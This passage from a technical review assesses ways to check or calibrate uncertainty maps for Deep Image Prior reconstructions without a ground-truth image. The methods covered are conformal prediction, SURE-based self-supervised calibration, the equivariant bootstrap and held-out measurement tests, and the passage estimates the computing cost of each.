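| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.13 | One | Only indirectly, since the dropout rate largely sets the width | Delays overfitting | Dropout rate |
| Mean-field inference | 2.2 | One | Yes at the normal temperature, but almost none at the tuned one | Little or no overfitting in denoising | Width of the prior, temperature |
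| Linearised Laplace | One fit, plus between 12 minutes and 35 hours to choose the prior for a walnut slice | One | Yes, through the noise variance | None | Penalty weight, length of the fit |
| Latent inference with a trained generator | Seconds to minutes after training, which can take weeks | Several, if the generator can make them and the approximation finds them | Yes, through the likelihood | Limits it to images the generator can make | The generator itself |
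| Ensemble of M refits | M | Up to M | No, unless each fit gets fresh noise | Averaging gained about 0.6 dB in two studies | Stopping time |

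## Can an uncertainty map be checked or corrected without the true image?

Calibration scores require the true image, but a DIP user has only one measurement. They can use true images of similar objects instead, or look in the data for signs of the error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses similar images with known true values to correct the size of error bars. It works with any reconstruction method. The simplest version works as follows.

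1. Collect M measurements with their true images, and reconstruct each one exactly as the new measurement will be reconstructed.
2. Give each a score, such as the error at a chosen pixel divided by the stated standard deviation there.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank k = (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted share of misses.
4. Multiply the new image's stated standard deviation by that score to get the half-width of the interval.

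Suppose a hospital has nine such scans, with scores of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.5. For 80% intervals, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 3.2. If the new reconstruction has a value of 0.60 and a stated standard deviation of 0.02, the interval is 0.60 ± (3.2 × 0.02), or 0.60 ± 0.064. A Gaussian 80% interval would have been ± 0.026, so the original error bars were 2.5 times too narrow.

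The method assumes that the ten scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new score then has an equal chance of every rank from 1 to 10, so it is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration score with probability 8/10. This doesn't require Gaussian errors or a good uncertainty map. A 95% interval, however, would need a tenth calibration score, and there are only nine, so the method could only return an infinitely wide interval. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration scans.

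The guarantee holds on average over new scans and possible calibration sets. For 80% intervals calibrated on nine scans, actual coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. For 90% intervals calibrated on 900 scans, the standard deviation is one point. Intervals can also have the right average coverage and still fail for some patients. If one patient in ten has a metal implant, intervals that always contain the truth for patients without implants and never for patients with them have 90% coverage.

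Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, apply the idea to whole images. They train a network to predict any quantile of each pixel's value, then use known true images to find two quantiles that have 90% of the true pixel values between them. On five tasks, including MRI and microscopy, the average miss rate (the share of true values outside the interval) was between 0.090 and 0.099, against a target of 0.1, but the standard deviations ranged from 0.029 to 0.099. The guarantee applies to all pixels pooled together, so intervals could still be too narrow along the edges.

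Uncorrected intervals can be very unreliable. For images with Poisson noise (random variation in photon counts), calibration moved the quantiles to about 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, so the network's nominal 90% interval would have been far too narrow.

Ye and colleagues also calibrated dropout and an ensemble of ten trained networks to the same target. On average, the ensemble's intervals were narrower than dropout's in all five tasks and narrower than QUTCC's in four. This supports using an ensemble's spread as the raw map when true images are available to correct its scale. Rescaling can make a map's intervals wide enough, but it can't correct a map that is high in the wrong places.

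These calibration sets ranged from 40 clean images to more than 82,000. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, which calibrates its ensemble similarly, acknowledges that reference images may be impossible to obtain for some problems.

### Estimating the error from noisy images

Everink, Tamo Amougou and Pereyra (2025), in *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems*, replace the true images with an estimate of the error. They use Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which for Gaussian noise of known variance s² is

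SURE = ‖y − A x̂‖² / m − s² + (2s² / m) div(A x̂)

Here m is the number of measurements, and the divergence, div, sums how much each predicted measurement changes when the corresponding data value changes. The divergence corrects for the noise that the reconstruction has copied.

The earlier model of overfitting, in which a network copies a fraction α of the noise, shows how this works. The mean squared residual is (1 − α)²s², and the divergence divided by m is α. SURE is therefore

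(1 − α)²s² − s² + 2αs² = α²s²

which is exactly the squared error. A network that copies all the noise has a residual of zero, but its SURE is s².

Everink and colleagues compute SURE for 900 noisy images and use these values as conformal scores. The resulting region contains every image x whose predicted measurements A x are close enough to those of the reconstruction. On 200 test images each for denoising and deblurring, coverage was close to the target at every confidence level and almost the same as with true images. Tamo Amougou, Pereyra and Pascal obtained similar results for Poisson noise, also with 900 calibration images, in *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025).

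The region limits the average error over the whole image, so it doesn't show which pixels are wrong. The method also needs many comparable measurements, though they don't have to be clean. The forward operator must have full rank, meaning that every possible change to the image changes its output. Otherwise the region is unbounded, because some changes to the image leave the output the same, however large they are.

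SURE is harder to compute for a DIP than for a trained network, because the divergence depends on how the final image changes with the data after thousands of optimisation steps. One could estimate the divergence by refitting to slightly perturbed data from the same starting weights. But Huang and colleagues warn that SURE can vary widely on a single DIP run and make stopping times unreliable. A calibration set would average out some of this variation, but the extra spread in the scores could still bias the threshold.

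### Simulating new measurements

A bootstrap tests the reconstruction method on a known image, the reconstruction x̂. The user simulates a measurement of x̂, adds fresh noise, reconstructs again and records how far the result is from x̂. Repeating this gives a distribution of errors, which the user takes as an estimate of the unknown error in x̂.

This works badly for missing data. In the two-pixel example, a measured value of 0.8 and a fixed start gave the reconstruction (0.8, 0.77). A noise-free simulated measurement of that image is again 0.8, so every refit returns (0.8, 0.77) and the estimated error is zero.

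Tachella and Pereyra (2023), in *Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems*, add a transformation such as a rotation or shift.

1. Transform the reconstruction at random.
2. Simulate a measurement of the transformed image, with fresh noise.
3. Reconstruct from that measurement.
4. Undo the transformation and compare the result with the original reconstruction.

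The mask or scanner stays in place while the image moves, so the simulated measurement misses different parts of the image. In the example, swapping the pixels gives (0.77, 0.80). Measuring only the first pixel and refitting from the same start gives (0.77, 0.743), an error of 0.057 at the unmeasured second pixel.

That estimate is better than zero but can still be far too small. If the true value of the missing pixel is 0.6, the actual error is 0.17, three times as large. The test image came from the same network, so it contains the smooth transition the network tends to produce instead of the edge in the true image. Undoing the swap also puts the error at pixel 1, which was measured. A map made this way partly shows how hard each pixel's content is to predict when hidden, rather than whether the scanner missed it.

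Tachella and Pereyra tested the method with trained networks on random measurements of handwritten digits, photographs with half the pixels missing, and CT from 40 angles. They drew 100 bootstrap samples per image and measured coverage, which is how often a region around the reconstruction contained the true image. Coverage was close to the target across confidence levels, while the plain bootstrap and two diffusion methods gave regions that were much too small on the larger images. The method also worked with networks trained only on measurements. But they had chosen the size of the rotations and shifts using 16 true images per problem, so these results still depended on having some true images.

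The method gains nothing from a transformation that gives the same result whether it is applied before measurement or after reconstruction. In a deblurring test with a fully convolutional network, shifts did no better than the plain bootstrap, while rotations gave accurate coverage. For CT with 60 parallel-beam projections spaced evenly over 180 degrees, a quarter turn only reorders the projections, so a user would need rotations that place them between the measured angles.

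Everink and colleagues note that the method struggles with denoising. Denoising is a poor case because every pixel is measured both before and after a transformation. The one-component model from the ensemble section suggests why this leads to poor estimates. If 5% of the starting value remains, the bootstrap estimates a squared error of 0.093, which is correct. If 90% remains, because the pattern is fine-grained and the network has barely begun to fit it, the bootstrap estimates 0.010 when the true squared error is 0.81. The reconstruction lacks this detail, so the simulated measurements lack it too, and the bootstrap estimate leaves out the error from losing it.

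### Calibrating the bootstrap without true images

Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues combine the bootstrap with SURE in *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). The bootstrap gives each image its own error threshold, and calibration multiplies all the thresholds by one factor. They compute an upper bound on the miss rate, using SURE in place of the true errors, and choose the smallest factor that keeps this bound below the target. Under the calibration's assumptions, the true miss rate then meets the target with 90% probability.

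They tested this on maps of dark matter, which astronomers infer from small distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. The calibration used 1,000 simulated observations with 100 bootstrap samples each, and the test used another 1,000. After calibration, coverage closely matched the target at all confidence levels. Without calibration, the equivariant bootstrap did better than the plain one, whose coverage was negligible at every level.

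The test conditions were favourable. The forward operator observes almost every direction, and the noise was Gaussian with the same known strength everywhere. The reconstruction method inverts the operator and smooths the result, so it is linear and its divergence is easy to compute. Aldridge and colleagues also note that one complete observation of the sky would be preferable in a real survey, but the calibration needs many exchangeable ones. Their method, like that of Everink and colleagues, gives a region for the whole image rather than an interval for each pixel.

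The combination also gives up part of the bootstrap's purpose. The bootstrap uses transformations to reveal errors in unobserved directions, but SURE measures only errors that affect the measurements. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the method may understate the error more as the forward operator misses more of the image.

### Comparing parts of one measurement

*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (Kim and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) proposes a way to detect when an object is unlike the images a prior was trained on, without needing any other images. The user reconstructs the object from several random subsets of its measurements and treats large differences between the results as a warning.

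A network trained on handwritten zeros reconstructed ten images of each digit from simulated CT scans with 11, 22 or 33 angles. The reconstructions varied less for zeros than for the other digits, and the difference was largest with 11 angles. Higher variation was also associated with larger errors, but the paper gives no intervals or coverage figures.

The proposal suggests splitting one scan into subsets, but the experiment simulated ten new scans of each digit. With 11 angles and 22 detector pixels, one scan has 242 measurements for an image of 784 pixels, while ten scans have 2,420. A user with that much data would do better to reconstruct from all of it. Splitting a single 11-angle scan would leave each subset with less data, so if most of the full reconstruction's error came from noise, the variation between the subset reconstructions would overstate that error.

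Kim and Fridovich-Keil expect the check to give false alarms when an image is unusually noisy and to miss unusual features that don't affect the measurements. A DIP has no training distribution, so the check would only measure how strongly its result depends on the choice of data. As with an ensemble, reconstructions that share a bias towards smoothness can agree and still be wrong.

A more direct test is to leave out some measurements, fit the network to the rest, and compare the map's predictions with the data left out. Suppose a is the row of A that produces one of these measurements, and Σ is the stated covariance of the image. The squared difference between the measurement and its prediction should then average

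a Σ aᵀ + s²

For a left-out pixel in denoising, the expected squared difference between the reconstruction and the noisy value should be the map's variance plus the noise variance. If the noise has standard deviation 0.10 and the map gives 0.03, the root-mean-square difference over many such pixels should be 0.104. A difference of 0.15 would imply a reconstruction error of about 0.11, nearly four times the map's value.

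Noise limits the power of this test. In the denoising experiments of Huang and colleagues, the noise variance was 0.0676 and the best reconstructions had a squared error of about 0.0054. Leaving out 2% of a 256 by 256 image gives 1,311 pixels, enough to estimate the squared error as 0.0054 ± 0.0029. Dividing these pixels into ten groups by stated uncertainty raises the margin within each group to about 0.009, which is larger than the error. With one image, a user could therefore detect a gross mistake in the overall scale of the uncertainty map but learn little about its pattern. The test is much stronger for inpainting when the observed pixels contain no noise.

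The pixels left out must also resemble the ones the user cares about. A single pixel removed at random has neighbours on all sides, so it is easier to predict than the middle of a large hole. Removing a patch as large as the hole gives a fairer test if the patch and the hole have similar content. The noise in the left-out data must be independent of the noise in the fitted data. Huang and colleagues show that a validation test counts any shared noise as part of the true image.

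### Directions that no measurement observes

Suppose v is a change to the image with A v = 0, where A is the forward operator. The images x and x + v then give exactly the same distribution of measurements. Any check that uses only these measurements, however many there are, is equally likely to pass whether the true image is x or x + v, even if the error bars contain x and miss x + v.

In the two-pixel example, the images (0.8, 0.77) and (0.8, 0.20) both give a measurement of 0.8. An interval from 0.70 to 0.84 for the missing pixel is right for the first image and wrong for the second, and no analysis of the measurement can determine which image produced it. In the walnut scan, at least 97% of the independent directions are likewise unmeasured. Many of them may matter little, since the fine-grained ones contribute little to a typical image, but the data can't confirm this for a particular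 walnut.

*Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes networks designed to change a reconstruction only in the directions that A does not observe. The fit to the data stays the same whatever they add, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the added content is real.

Leaving out measurements can test some of these directions indirectly. If a user fits the walnut to 50 of its 60 angles, the other ten provide 1,280 measurements, many of them sensitive to features that the first 50 did not measure. Passing this test would make the map more credible, but directions that none of the 60 angles cover would remain untested. Testing those requires different measurements, such as extra angles, or an assumption that the image resembles others. Conformal prediction with true images makes that assumption, and the equivariant bootstrap makes a related one about symmetry.

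A user can at least check that the uncertainty is high where data are scarce. *Position-Blind Ptychography* (2025) does this for a microscopy method that reconstructs an object from diffraction patterns recorded at many positions. In its simulation, the positions covered only the central quarter of the image. Without an image prior, the uncertainty rose in the outer part. With a prior learned from data, the map did not reflect the lack of measurements well, possibly because the strong prior made the method overconfident. A DIP map that failed this check would be suspect, but one that passed could still have error bars of the wrong size.

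### What the checks would cost for a DIP

A DIP can in principle be used with left-out measurements, comparisons between subsets, conformal prediction with true images and the equivariant bootstrap, because these methods need only a procedure that turns measurements into an image. Methods based on SURE also need that procedure's divergence. The main obstacle is time, since a DIP needs a new fit for each bootstrap sample, whereas a trained network needs only one evaluation.

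The next table is based on the 63.5 minutes that one knee slice took on one graphics processor in the MRI study with untrained networks. The numbers of images and samples come from the published tests, except in the first row. The table excludes the fits needed to produce the uncertainty map itself.

| Check | Other images needed | DIP fits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out measurements | None | 1 | 1 hour |
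| Random subsets | None | 10 | 11 hours |
| Conformal prediction, smallest set in QUTCC | 40 with known truth | 40 | 42 hours |
| Equivariant bootstrap | 16 with known truth, to choose the transformations | 100 per image | 4.4 days per image |
| Conformal prediction with SURE | 900 noisy | 1,800, with one refit each for the divergence | 79 days |
| Bootstrap calibrated with SURE | 1,000 noisy | About 100,000 | 12 years |

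Other fits are much faster. The pretrained DIP for the walnut took under 0.1 hours, which would cut the time in the last row to just over a year at most. The fits can also run in parallel on several processors, and calibration only has to be done once if later measurements are comparable. Starting every bootstrap refit from the weights of the original reconstruction would save more time, but it could keep the refits close to that reconstruction and make the estimated error too small.

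There appears to be no published test of conformal prediction or equivariant bootstrapping on a DIP. Huang and colleagues leave some pixels out of the fit and choose the stopping time to make the error on them small, so the same pixels could not also give an unbiased test of the uncertainty map. That test would need a second group of held-out pixels.
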